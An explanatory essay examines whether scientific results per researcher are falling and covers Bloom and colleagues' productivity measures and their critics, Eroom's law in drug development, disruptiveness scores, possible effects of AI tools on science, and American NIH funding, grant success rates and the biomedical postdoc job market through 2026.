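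The largest study of AI in research, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The papers go back to 1980, so "AI" here includes decades of machine learning for tasks other than writing, such as classifying images, and includes chatbots only at the end of the period. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

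A scientist with a big dataset, a computing budget and several doctoral students is more likely to use AI and would publish more than average without it, so AI does not necessarily triple a scientist's output. Prolific authors also have more chances to count as AI users. If one paper in 20 used AI at random, a scientist with three papers would have a 14% chance of being an AI user, and one with 30 papers would have a 79% chance. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect on output. Comparing the same people before and after they adopt AI removes some of this bias, but not all, because scientists often take up a new method when they get a new grant or post.

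The growth in the total number of papers is also hard to reconcile with a threefold effect. If AI tripled its users' output and a tenth of all researchers adopted it, papers per researcher would rise by 20%. Papers per researcher rose by about 1% between 2014 and 2018, when machine learning was spreading quickly through the sciences.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted papers cover a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. They mapped the papers so that similar ones lie close together, then compared how widely the two groups were spread. The result is therefore mainly a difference between two groups of papers, and it doesn't mean that the range of topics in science as a whole has shrunk by 5%.

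Selection may explain this gap too. Machine learning needs a lot of data, so scientists use it on topics that have it, and those topics may have been close together before anyone applied AI to them. More worryingly, scientists may be leaving topics with little data for topics where AI works well. Questions that require slow new measurements would then lose researchers, even as the number of papers kept rising.

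## Results per researcher: computer chips, crops and medicines

Economists measure how much each researcher discovers by choosing a result people care about, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip, and comparing its growth with the research effort behind it.

The best-known attempt is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They use the first section's measure of research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, but apply it to results such as these instead of a stock of ideas. Growth can stay steady while research productivity falls if the number of researchers rises fast enough.

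Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" from companies' reported research spending, not from a headcount. They divide that spending by the average income of a college-educated man. A company that spends $1 billion in a year when this income is $100,000 counts as having 10,000 effective researchers, even if half of the money went on machines. Because the measure combines thinking with laboratory capacity, a fall in research productivity doesn't show which of the two is scarce.

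### Computer chips

Since 1971 the number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is growth of 41% a year, or 35% with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues use the 35% figure and treat it as constant up to 2014.

To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues start with the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM also research other things, so the team uses each one's patents to estimate the share of its research spending that went on semiconductors. After dividing the spending by income, they find that the effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971.

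Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell 18-fold. If 100 effective researchers produced the 35% growth in 1971, each accounted for 0.35 percentage points. In 2014 there would have been 1,800 of them, each accounting for about 0.02 points. Research productivity fell 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have been doubling every 41 days by 2014.

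The 18-fold figure depends on whose research spending is counted. Scaling each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents gives a fall of only 8-fold, while a broader count gives 26-fold. Counting only Intel's spending would give 347-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

Chips improved enormously over this period, but progress did not accelerate, because the doubling time was two years at both the start and the end. The industry kept it there by increasing its research effort by almost 7% a year. If the effort had stopped growing while research kept getting harder, the doubling time would have lengthened.

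### Crops, drugs and diseases

Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for four American crops, for new drugs and for deaths from cancer and heart disease. The table shows some of their results.

| Result | Years | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold |
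| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Wheat yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, all cancers, per paper | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold |
| Years of life saved, all cancers, per trial | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold |
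| Years of life saved, heart disease, per trial | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold |

Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The growth in research effort is much less certain, because corn research grew either 5-fold or 23-fold depending on whether work on pesticides and weedkillers is counted. Results per researcher fell for every crop except cotton, where they rose only if that work is counted.

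The disease figures are the weakest. Bloom and colleagues could not find research spending by disease, so they used the number of papers about it in PubMed, or the number reporting clinical trials. Changes in publishing can increase the number of papers, which lowers measured productivity. For cancer, they also relied on five-year survival after diagnosis, which improves when screening finds tumours earlier, even if nobody lives longer. Still, the cancer figures give a reason not to assume that research always gets harder, because research productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell.

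### New drugs per research dollar

In a 2012 paper, Scannell and three colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold, according to the Independent Institute's *The Decline in R&D Efficiency in the Drug Industry*. Scannell's team named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

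The fall looks steeper than the one in the table partly because it starts in 1950 and partly because wages rise faster than prices. Halving every nine years would give a 17-fold fall between 1970 and 2007. Bloom and colleagues, who adjust for wages, find an 11-fold fall over that period.

In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell compares this decline with the cost of the tools drug companies use. Some became cheaper at about the pace of Moore's law, and DNA sequencing even faster, but the number of drugs per dollar still fell roughly a hundredfold. Cheaper sequencing may have had little effect because sequencing was never what held drug development back, or because companies used it to pursue the wrong targets.

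*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a reader's summary of the original paper, lists three main causes:

- New drugs have to improve on the old ones, which remain available as cheap generics.
- Regulators have become stricter.
- Companies moved towards screening chemicals against a single molecular target, although biologists still understand many diseases poorly.

Better thinking could help with the third cause, but it would do little about the first two.

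The decline in research productivity for new drugs then reversed. In the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues report that productivity was down 11-fold by 2007 but only 5-fold by 2014, so it more than doubled in seven years. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, also finds a recovery and dates its start to around 2010. Two likely reasons are that genetic evidence helped companies choose better targets, and that companies moved into rare diseases, where trials can be smaller.

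The recovery has probably not continued at that pace. The FDA's drug centre approved 41 new drugs in 2014 and 50 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, research spending by members of the main American industry association nearly doubled in cash terms, growing faster than inflation and the rise in approvals combined. Counting approvals is a crude measure, though, because a cure for hepatitis C counts the same as a slightly better antihistamine.

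### Is a constant growth rate the right yardstick?

These results depend on what counts as one unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises output by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the chip result reverses if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors. In 2014 the industry added more than a million times as many transistors per chip as in 1971, with 18 times the effort, so research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold.

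Measuring progress in fixed amounts makes little sense for chips. An extra 2,000 transistors would have roughly doubled the number on a 1971 processor, but would make almost no difference to a chip with billions. Fixed amounts are more plausible for crops, because yields have risen by about the same number of bushels each year. Yet research productivity still falls by this measure. If the yearly gain in corn yield stayed constant while seed research grew 23-fold, the gain per researcher fell by a factor of 23 instead of 52.

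Guzey and colleagues also object that the measure of progress changes between cases. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth for crops but years of life gained for medicine, on the grounds that life expectancy rises in a straight line. If analysts choose the measure that makes past progress look steady, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and they argued that if exponentially growing effort produces only straight-line growth in a result, exponential growth is clearly getting harder to achieve. This is a good reply on whether science is speeding up, which depends on the doubling time. But it doesn't justify their paper's title, because their measure can fall even when each researcher produces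 more, as in the first section's example.

### Additive growth in the whole economy

The same dispute arises for the economy as a whole, where the usual measure of progress is total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more machines can't explain. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, the growth in total factor productivity per unit of research effort, has fallen by a factor of 41, halving every 13 years.

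In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year, not exponentially by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, set American productivity at 1 in 1947 and find that it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was 2.5% growth at first and 1.25% once productivity had doubled. When they fitted both models to data from 1947 to 1983 and forecast productivity up to 2019, the additive model came close and the exponential model predicted far too much growth. In a panel of 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

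The additive model may not hold over centuries. Philippon finds that the amount added each year changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and a series of rising straight lines can look much like an exponential. A participant in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that found exponentials fit the longer record better and that the straight line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from how the model treats errors.

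If Philippon is right, the slowdown in percentage growth since the 1970s does not mean that innovation has weakened, but results per researcher have still fallen. With a constant yearly gain and 23 times the effort, each unit of effort contributes 1/23 as much as it did before, rather than 1/41.

A more damaging objection is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of discovery. Guzey and colleagues note that US productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although the country had not lost the technology developed in between.

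This objection matters because the case studies depend on the economy-wide figure for support. Corn and transistors are old targets, and researchers may find them harder to improve while making easy discoveries in new fields. Bloom and colleagues address this possibility with total factor productivity. Without it, they have strong evidence that progress on a fixed target takes increasing research effort, but little evidence about science as a whole.

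### How much does a researcher cost?

Results also depend on how economists convert research spending into a number of researchers. Dividing spending by average graduate income may overstate the growth in research effort. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and average graduate income would then rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability.

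Bloom and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first assumed that researchers' pay rose one percentage point a year faster than graduate income, and then replaced graduate income with GDP per person. The fall in research productivity for chips shrinks from 6.8% a year to 5.8% in the first test and 5.6% in the second, which reduces the total fall from 18-fold to about 12-fold and 11-fold. For new drugs, the total fall shrinks from about fivefold to threefold. Productivity still declines, though the size of the decline is clearly uncertain.

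Guzey and colleagues reply that pay barely reflects talent. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who was about to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 22% more than the average graduate. They then try to explain away the 18-fold rise in chip research. Counting only semiconductor patents reduces it to 8-fold. They halve this because semiconductors now have more uses, divide it by four because the best engineers may have moved into software, and halve it again because older companies are slower.

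The first step comes from Bloom and colleagues' own table, but the other three are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues say they don't believe true effort stayed constant. The last step also treats lower productivity as if it were less effort. If bureaucracy makes a company's researchers half as productive, research productivity really has halved, and the remedy is a better-run company.

### Concepts, famous papers and disruption

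Other researchers have tried to measure new knowledge directly from papers. Milojević, for example, counted phrases in titles and found that the count grew far more slowly than the number of papers and stalled after 2004. In an earlier version of the count, from 2015, which covered 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, she also compared teams of different sizes. A fixed number of papers by large teams covered a narrower range of topics than the same number by small teams. This doesn't prove that adding people to a team narrows its thinking, because large teams may work on questions that need expensive equipment.

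In 2021 Chu and Evans studied citations among about 90 million papers. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already famous, and the list of its most-cited papers changed more slowly. They argue that readers with too much to read rely on well-known work, which makes it hard for a new idea to get enough attention. Another explanation is that large fields are often mature, with foundations that don't need replacing. Scientists also keep citing standard methods papers out of habit.

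The most widely reported measure is the "disruptiveness" score that Park, Leahey and Funk applied in *Nature* in 2023 to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The score for a paper is

disruptiveness = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite it alone, two cite both and two cite only its references, it scores (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on. Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by more than 90%.

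Even at face value, the result is only a fall in the average score. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers rose sharply, which suggests that breakthroughs have not become more frequent despite much more research. The score also misses some obvious breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, note that it does not class AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Also, as reference lists get longer, later papers become more likely to share a reference with any given paper, which lowers that paper's score.

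Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline comes from faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most papers listed without references do have them, and such gaps are more common among older papers. If all properly recorded papers scored 0, but references were missing for 10% of papers in 1950 and 1% in 2010, the average score would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, a 90% decline, even though science had not changed.

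Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant and large enough to matter when they leave these papers out. They added that the database Holst and colleagues used has almost three times as many papers without references as the one they used. But with tens of millions of papers, even a small decline can be statistically significant, and the size of the remaining decline depends on the database and the exclusions. Some decline is likely, but the original figure of more than 90% is no longer a reliable estimate of its size.

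Kapoor and Narayanan add a measure based on Nobel Prizes. In 1970, about 90% of winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer. It could also mean that they have become more common, since the number of prizes is fixed and more worthy discoveries would lead to longer waits.

### Why results per researcher fell

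The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Bloom and colleagues describe this with a number, β, where each doubling of a result multiplies the effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate by 2^β. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of the transistor count raises the required effort by 15%. For the American economy they estimate it at 3.4, so a doubling of productivity raises the required effort more than tenfold. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the transistor count doubled more than 20 times.

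On this explanation, extra thinking speeds up progress for a while. If all research effort rose a hundredfold and stayed there, growth would at first rise a hundredfold, then slow as research got harder, returning to its original rate once economy-wide productivity had risen about fourfold. If only thinking rose a hundredfold, and laboratory capacity limited the increase in research effort to 3.3-fold, as in one of the first section's examples, growth would return to its original rate once productivity had risen about 40%. Both results use a β estimated from total factor productivity, so they are illustrations more than forecasts.

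Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that science is running out of easy discoveries, because new tools and new fields keep supplying more. Genetics and computer science, for example, barely existed a century ago. The recovery in drug development is also hard to explain if easy discoveries only become scarcer.

A second explanation is that scientists have more to learn before they can contribute. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and research teams were growing. If this is the main problem, training more people helps less and less, since each new scientist studies for longer and then knows a smaller part of the field. AI would help much more, because developers train a system once and can then run thousands of copies. It would be especially useful for problems that need knowledge from several specialties.

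The third explanation is that universities and funders reward the wrong work. They find papers easier to count than progress, so scientists have reason to choose safe projects that reliably produce papers. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research by Rzhetsky and colleagues, who found that biomedical scientists increasingly concentrate on molecules already known to be important. If this explanation is right, extra thinking would produce more safe papers unless the rewards changed.

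Pressure to publish can't be the whole explanation, because research productivity fell just as clearly in the chip industry, where companies make money from better chips, not papers. But companies have bad incentives too. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues cite research by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. If one company tests a useless target and keeps the failure secret, four competitors may each pay to learn the same thing. Publishing the first result would help more than additional thinking at all five companies.

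### Could AI widen the gap between papers and progress?

Kapoor and Narayanan call the gap between growth in papers and growth in results the "production-progress paradox", and they expect AI to widen it. They think scientists' limited attention slows progress, so they compare AI tools that speed up the writing of papers to extra lanes on a highway where a toll booth causes the delay. If AI doubles the number of papers but scientists read no more, the average paper gets half as many readers, and unfamiliar ideas probably lose the most.

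They also expect more errors. Few scientists have much training in software engineering, and peer reviewers rarely check code. Even before chatbots, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. If other teams build on a mistaken paper, they can lose far more time than it took to write.

Their third worry is that accurate predictions could lead scientists to keep a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements well by adding circles to their orbits, so better predictions alone would not have led them to the right theory. More recently, a model trained on 10 million planetary orbits learned to predict orbits without learning the law of gravity.

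These arguments show how AI could slow science, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't measure whether it has. They wrote in July 2025 about the tools of that time, and they accept that AI could also find errors in papers and code. It could also relieve the shortage of attention if scientists trusted it to pick out the five papers that matter from 500.

The danger is greatest in fields where a published paper is the final product and nobody has to use the result. A chip maker soon finds out whether a new design works, and a drug company that uses AI to propose ten times as many molecules has nothing to sell until one of them passes a clinical trial.

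## Too many scientists for the money: American biomedical research since 1998

Medical research effort has grown much faster than its results, so the field may have more scientists than it can use. Four leading American biologists made a version of this claim in 2014. Their evidence came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for much of the biomedical research at American universities. About 82% of its budget goes to outside institutions, where it supports more than 300,000 people. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, but a few years later grants were much harder to win than before the doubling.

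### The doubling and the drop in success rates

NIH's budget grew from $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2023), or almost 15% a year. The growth then stopped abruptly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), purchasing power peaked in 2003, declined for more than a decade, then partly recovered between 2016 and 2023. The 2026 budget is 75% larger than the 2003 budget in cash but buys 10.3% less research, so the price of research has risen by about 95% since 2003.

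The table covers research project grants, NIH's main type. The figures before 2023 are rounded.

| Fiscal year | NIH budget | Applications | New awards and renewals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $13.7 billion | 24,000 | 7,500 | 31% |
| 2003 | $27.2 billion | 35,000 | 10,400 | 30% |
| 2013 | $29 billion | 49,600 | 8,300 | 17% |
| 2023 | $47.7 billion | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| 2024 | $47.3 billion | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
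| 2025 | $47.0 billion | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

While the budget doubled, the number of awards rose by only about 40%. One reason, according to Berg in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, is that many NIH institutes used the new money to start team projects, often worth several million dollars each. Berg, who became director of one of the institutes in 2003, adds that this kept success rates from rising to a level that might have caused political trouble.

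Between 2003 and 2013, applications rose by about 42% and awards fell by 20%. The fall in awards alone would have brought the success rate down to 24% in 2013, and the rise in applications alone would have brought it down to 21%. The extra applications therefore lowered the success rate slightly more than the loss of awards did.

The number of new awards also changes sharply when the budget changes, because NIH usually pays for a grant one year at a time. Suppose an agency has $400 million a year, and every grant costs $1 million a year for four years. It can start 100 grants a year, because the other $300 million goes to grants from the previous three years. If its budget rises by 10%, it can start 140 grants that year. If the budget then stays at $440 million, the number of new grants falls by 29% the next year, back to 100, because the agency still has to pay for the extra 40.

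Berg found that applications grew fastest just after the doubling ended. Some of this growth came from the same people applying more often, so in 2016 Michael Lauer, then head of NIH's external research office, counted individual applicants instead. The number of scientists who applied for a research project grant at least once rose from about 60,000 between 1999 and 2003 to almost 90,000 between 2011 and 2015. The number who won at least one rose only slightly, from about 26,000 to 28,000, so the share of applicants who won fell from 43% to 31%.

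### Fewer awards from the same budget in 2025

The drop in success rates since 2023 has a different cause. The Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 41% for 2026, but Congress increased it by 1% instead. The 2025 budget had also been almost flat. Yet NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that new awards and renewals fell by 20.5% in 2025, while total spending on research project grants rose by 3%.

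NIH attributes the fall partly to paying for more grants in full at the start. The agency in the example above, with $400 million, has $100 million free each year. If it spends half of that paying for grants up front, at $4 million each, it can start about 62 grants that year instead of 100. But it will owe less the next year, so it can start about 94 grants then and 109 the year after. Each grant costs $4 million either way, so the long-run average stays at 100.

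Actual awards recovered similarly. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), which counts all types of grant, new awards and renewals fell 19% in 2025 but ended fiscal 2026 only 2% below their 2024 level. The total number of awards, which includes yearly payments to existing projects, kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026. Some of that fall is only a change in accounting, because a grant paid in full up front needs no yearly payments.

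Young scientists did especially well in 2026. The number who won standard research grants fell to 1,144 in 2025 (NIH, February 2026), then rose to a record 1,648 in 2026 (NIH press release, October 2026). The 13% success rate in 2025 therefore resulted partly from the switch to paying up front, and is poor evidence of a sudden surplus of scientists.

Late payments did more lasting damage. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that 3.9% of yearly renewals came at least 90 days late in fiscal 2025 and 2.7% in 2026, up from 0.7% in the four years before. Universities often lend laboratories money to cover a gap, but usually for no more than 90 days. Tham and colleagues studied earlier gaps by linking university payrolls to tax records. In laboratories with a single major NIH grant, a gap of more than 30 days raised a worker's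 chance of having no US job by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of those without a US job seem to have left the country for good. The data come from years when gaps were rarer and other laboratories had more money to hire people who lost their jobs.

The budget for 2027 is still undecided. The administration proposed a 12.3% cut, according to *Analysis of Proposed NIH Budget Cut* (2026) by United for Medical Research, which advocates for NIH funding. As of late November 2026, a temporary law was keeping spending near its 2026 level until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

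### Why laboratories kept training people

The number of biomedical graduate students in the United States doubled between 1979 and 2009, and the number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates who hold temporary posts) roughly tripled, according to Bourne in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*. New doctorates in the biological sciences rose from under 6,000 a year in the late 1990s to more than 8,000 by 2012, and have recently been around 9,000.

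Training takes so long that much of this growth arrived after the money had stopped growing. An American doctorate took 6.5 years on average, so a student who started one in 2001, in the middle of the doubling, would have finished in about 2007. After five years as a postdoc, they would have looked for a permanent post in about 2012, when NIH's purchasing power was far below its peak.

Even without a boom, professors train many more people than are needed to replace them. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the average biomedical professor produces 6.3 new PhDs over a career. In a field of constant size, only about one in six of them can become a professor.

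Universities keep recruiting because students and postdocs do most of the laboratory work. Benderly, in *Does the U.S. Produce Too Many Scientists?*, put a postdoc's pay at about $40,000 a year for a 60- to 80-hour week, or between $10 and $13 an hour. The labour economist Michael Teitelbaum told her that a department with grants for 15 graduate assistants and 10 postdocs may see a shortage if too few people apply, even when there are no jobs for them afterwards.

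For example, suppose a field has 1,000 laboratories. Each has five trainees, who stay for five years, and a head, who serves for 30. Every year 1,000 trainees leave, but only about 33 heads retire. If half as many people wanted to train, the laboratories would lose half their trainees and have too few people to run their experiments, yet there would still be about 15 candidates for each post as head.

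### The case for training fewer scientists

Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, trace the field's problems to the assumption that it would grow forever. The four biologists included Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University, and Harold Varmus, a Nobel laureate who then headed the National Cancer Institute. They argue that the field trains more scientists than universities, government and companies can absorb, and that the resulting competition makes everyone's research worse because scientists spend their time on grant applications, propose safe projects and rush into print.

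A field with too many scientists can still be short of time to think about science, because applying for grants takes so much of it. Von Hippel and von Hippel surveyed astronomers and psychologists in the United States and found that the lead scientist spent an average of 116 hours on a grant proposal. If biologists take as long, a scientist spends about 390 hours writing proposals for each grant won at a success rate of 30%, and about 890 hours at 13%. The 62,592 applications in 2025 would have taken lead scientists more than 3,600 years of full-time work, not counting the time of co-authors and reviewers.

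AI could make this worse, because scientists can use it to write more proposals for the same amount of money, which would do little for research. In July 2025 NIH announced a limit of six applications per lead scientist per year, after one scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

Alberts and colleagues make several proposals:

- Congress should publish a five-year spending plan and update it every year.
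- NIH should support graduate students through fellowships and training grants instead of their professors' research grants.
- Postdocs should earn more, and research grants should pay for them only for a limited number of years.
- Laboratories should employ more permanent staff scientists and fewer trainees.
- Funders should give more weight to the originality and overall quality of a scientist's work, and less to the details of one project.
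- The government should gradually stop rewarding universities for expanding on borrowed money and for paying professors entirely from grants.

The proposal to hire more staff scientists most directly addresses the contradiction between cheap labour and scarce careers, but it costs money. If a postdoc costs $65,000 a year and a staff scientist $100,000, a laboratory with a payroll of $650,000 can employ ten postdocs or about six staff scientists. Each staff scientist would have to do at least 50% more than a postdoc to keep the laboratory's output the same. That is plausible in work that takes years to master, since a postdoc who has just learned a difficult technique may be about to leave. Alberts and colleagues accept that research would cost more and laboratories would shrink, but they don't estimate the effect on discoveries.

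Bourne wants more drastic changes. He would end NIH support for most students after five years and tax universities about $7,500 for every foreign postdoc. He points to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where students took 4.6 years to earn a doctorate and had no difficulty finding good postdoc positions. The school admits ten or fewer students a year and gives them close attention, so a large university might not get the same result.

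Neither proposal depends on the claim that extra scientists add nothing. Alberts and colleagues write that more funding would bring great benefits, and they hope the field will keep growing. They object to the ratio of people to money, which Congress could also improve by adding money. They doubt the improvement would last, because universities have always responded to larger budgets by hiring more people. The doubling of the NIH budget is evidence for their view.

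### Jobs, pay and the shortage of postdocs

NIH's leaders were less sure of a surplus. In 2013 its director, Francis Collins, and his deputy for external research, Sally Rockey, wrote that there was "no definitive evidence" that the number of new PhDs exceeded the number of jobs, as Jacobson (2014) reports in *U.S. biomedical research is overcrowded and underfunded, critics say*. Bourne called this a delaying tactic, because NIH had failed to track its own trainees.

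The unemployment rate among people with doctorates in science and engineering is usually about 1% to 2%, well below the national average. But the rate only measures whether they have a job, so a biologist who becomes a patent lawyer counts as employed, as does one who takes a fourth postdoc for lack of anything better.

Figures for the whole technical workforce are even less informative about biologists. The National Science Board reports that median pay in 2024 was $80,000 for workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and $60,000 for others. But its definition of STEM covers 37 million people, over a quarter of American workers, and most of them don't do biological research.

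In *STEM Crisis or STEM Surplus? Yes and Yes* (2015), Xue and Larson looked at fields and employers separately. They compared the job market to taxi stands, with taxis waiting for passengers at some and passengers waiting for taxis at others. Universities had more PhDs than permanent posts in most fields, especially biomedicine. Companies were short of software developers and petroleum engineers, and government agencies couldn't find enough nuclear engineers who were US citizens, but extra cell biologists would not fill those jobs.

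Pay is better evidence than unemployment. Kahn and Ginther found in 2017 that biomedical PhDs who started as postdocs earned about a fifth less over their first 15 years than those who went straight into other jobs. Companies clearly value these people, which is evidence against a surplus across the whole economy. The pay gap is consistent with a surplus of applicants for academic careers, since people give up a lot of money for a chance at one.

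If scientists were scarce, more research spending should also raise their pay. Teitelbaum argued that salaries had not risen as they would in a shortage. But the economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that federal research spending had raised scientists' pay significantly. If spending rises by 10% and pay rises by 4%, a laboratory that spends only on pay can buy just under 6% more research. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignored this effect overstated the benefits of government research spending by 30% to 50%.

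Both can be right, because Goolsbee's strongest results came from defence research. A surge in military spending can't quickly produce more aeronautical engineers, and security rules limit recruitment abroad. Biomedical laboratories could hire postdocs from other countries, and Benderly reports that at least half of all postdocs in the United States were not citizens. So when NIH's budget doubled, laboratories could add people without raising pay much. Experienced laboratory heads were probably scarcer, since each takes more than a decade to train, but the shortage of junior researchers was brief.

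The number of postdocs in the biological and medical sciences fell from 40,970 in 2010 to 38,719 in 2013, according to Garrison and colleagues, so it was already shrinking when Alberts and colleagues wrote that it was growing rapidly. By 2022 many professors were complaining that they couldn't fill postdoc posts. In 2023 a committee of NIH advisers recommended a minimum postdoc salary of $70,000, and the next year NIH raised its starting rate to about $61,000.

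This change weakens the claim that biomedicine will always produce too many trainees, because people did respond to bad prospects, though slowly. The average age at which scientists win their first major NIH grant has also stopped rising. It was 42 in 2010, and NIH gives the same age for 2025. Yet competition for grants got worse even as postdocs became scarcer. As in the example of the 1,000 laboratories, a shortage of postdocs did not create more jobs for laboratory heads.

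### How universities spend research money

Universities spend a little over two-fifths of their research money on pay and benefits, according to the National Science Foundation's yearly survey, and about a quarter on overheads such as buildings, electricity and administration. They spend only 2% to 3% on large equipment, and most of the rest on supplies, animals, travel and payments to partner institutions. These shares cover all fields and change little from year to year.

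Laboratories may still be short of equipment, even though it accounts for a small share of spending. Lack of a cheap input can stop an experiment if nothing can replace it, and a university may spend little on microscopes because funders rarely pay for them. Overheads also buy laboratory capacity, including rooms for mice and electricity for freezers. In 2025 the administration tried to cap NIH's overhead payments at 15% of direct costs. Congress kept them at the rates already negotiated with each university, as The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) explains.

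The share spent on pay overstates spending on thinking because it includes pay for the people who run the experiments. If bench work takes a third of paid time, which is a guess, thinking accounts for only about 29% of university research spending. In the first section's example, a weight of 70% on thinking led to a 25-fold rise in research effort. With a weight of 29%, the same increase in thinking would raise research effort less than fourfold.

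Spending shares also don't show how laboratories change their spending when their funding changes. Laboratories that lose funding often dismiss people, because they have already paid for their equipment. The Greater Bay Area Cancer Registry in California received $5.4 million from the National Cancer Institute in 2024 and $3.7 million in 2026, a cut of 31%. Its head, Scarlett Lin Gomez, told WXXI News that she had let go about seven of her roughly 50 staff and expected to lose five or six more.

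### What one more grant adds

If the field had too many scientists in the strong sense, funding another one would produce almost nothing. The best-known test seems at first to support this. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared scientists who applied for NIH grants from 1980 to 2000 and whose scores fell just above or just below the funding cutoff. The two groups should have been about equally able, so a difference in their later output is probably due to the grant. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

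But many scientists who missed the cutoff found money elsewhere or won an NIH grant on a later attempt. Suppose the winner receives $1.7 million and the loser raises $1.3 million from other sources. The comparison then measures the effect of only the extra $400,000, which looks far too small when judged against the full $1.7 million. If the loser's money came from a foundation, some other scientist probably went without it, and the study doesn't count the papers that scientist would have written.

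Studies of larger units avoid some of this problem. Payne and Siow (2003) compared universities whose federal funding rose because their graduates sat on important committees in Congress. An extra $1 million produced about ten more papers, 17 times as many per dollar as in Jacob and Lefgren's study. This estimate may be too high for the country as a whole, because a university with new money can hire productive scientists away from its rivals.

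Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied entire areas of research instead. NIH ranks each application mainly against others before the same review committee, so an area can receive extra money by luck when its applications face weak competition. They traced the later results through citations in company patents and found that an extra $10 million for an area led to between two and three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Patents are a crude measure of discovery, as they acknowledge, but this result includes benefits to people who never received the grant, so it is better evidence than Jacob and Lefgren's of what a larger NIH budget would achieve.

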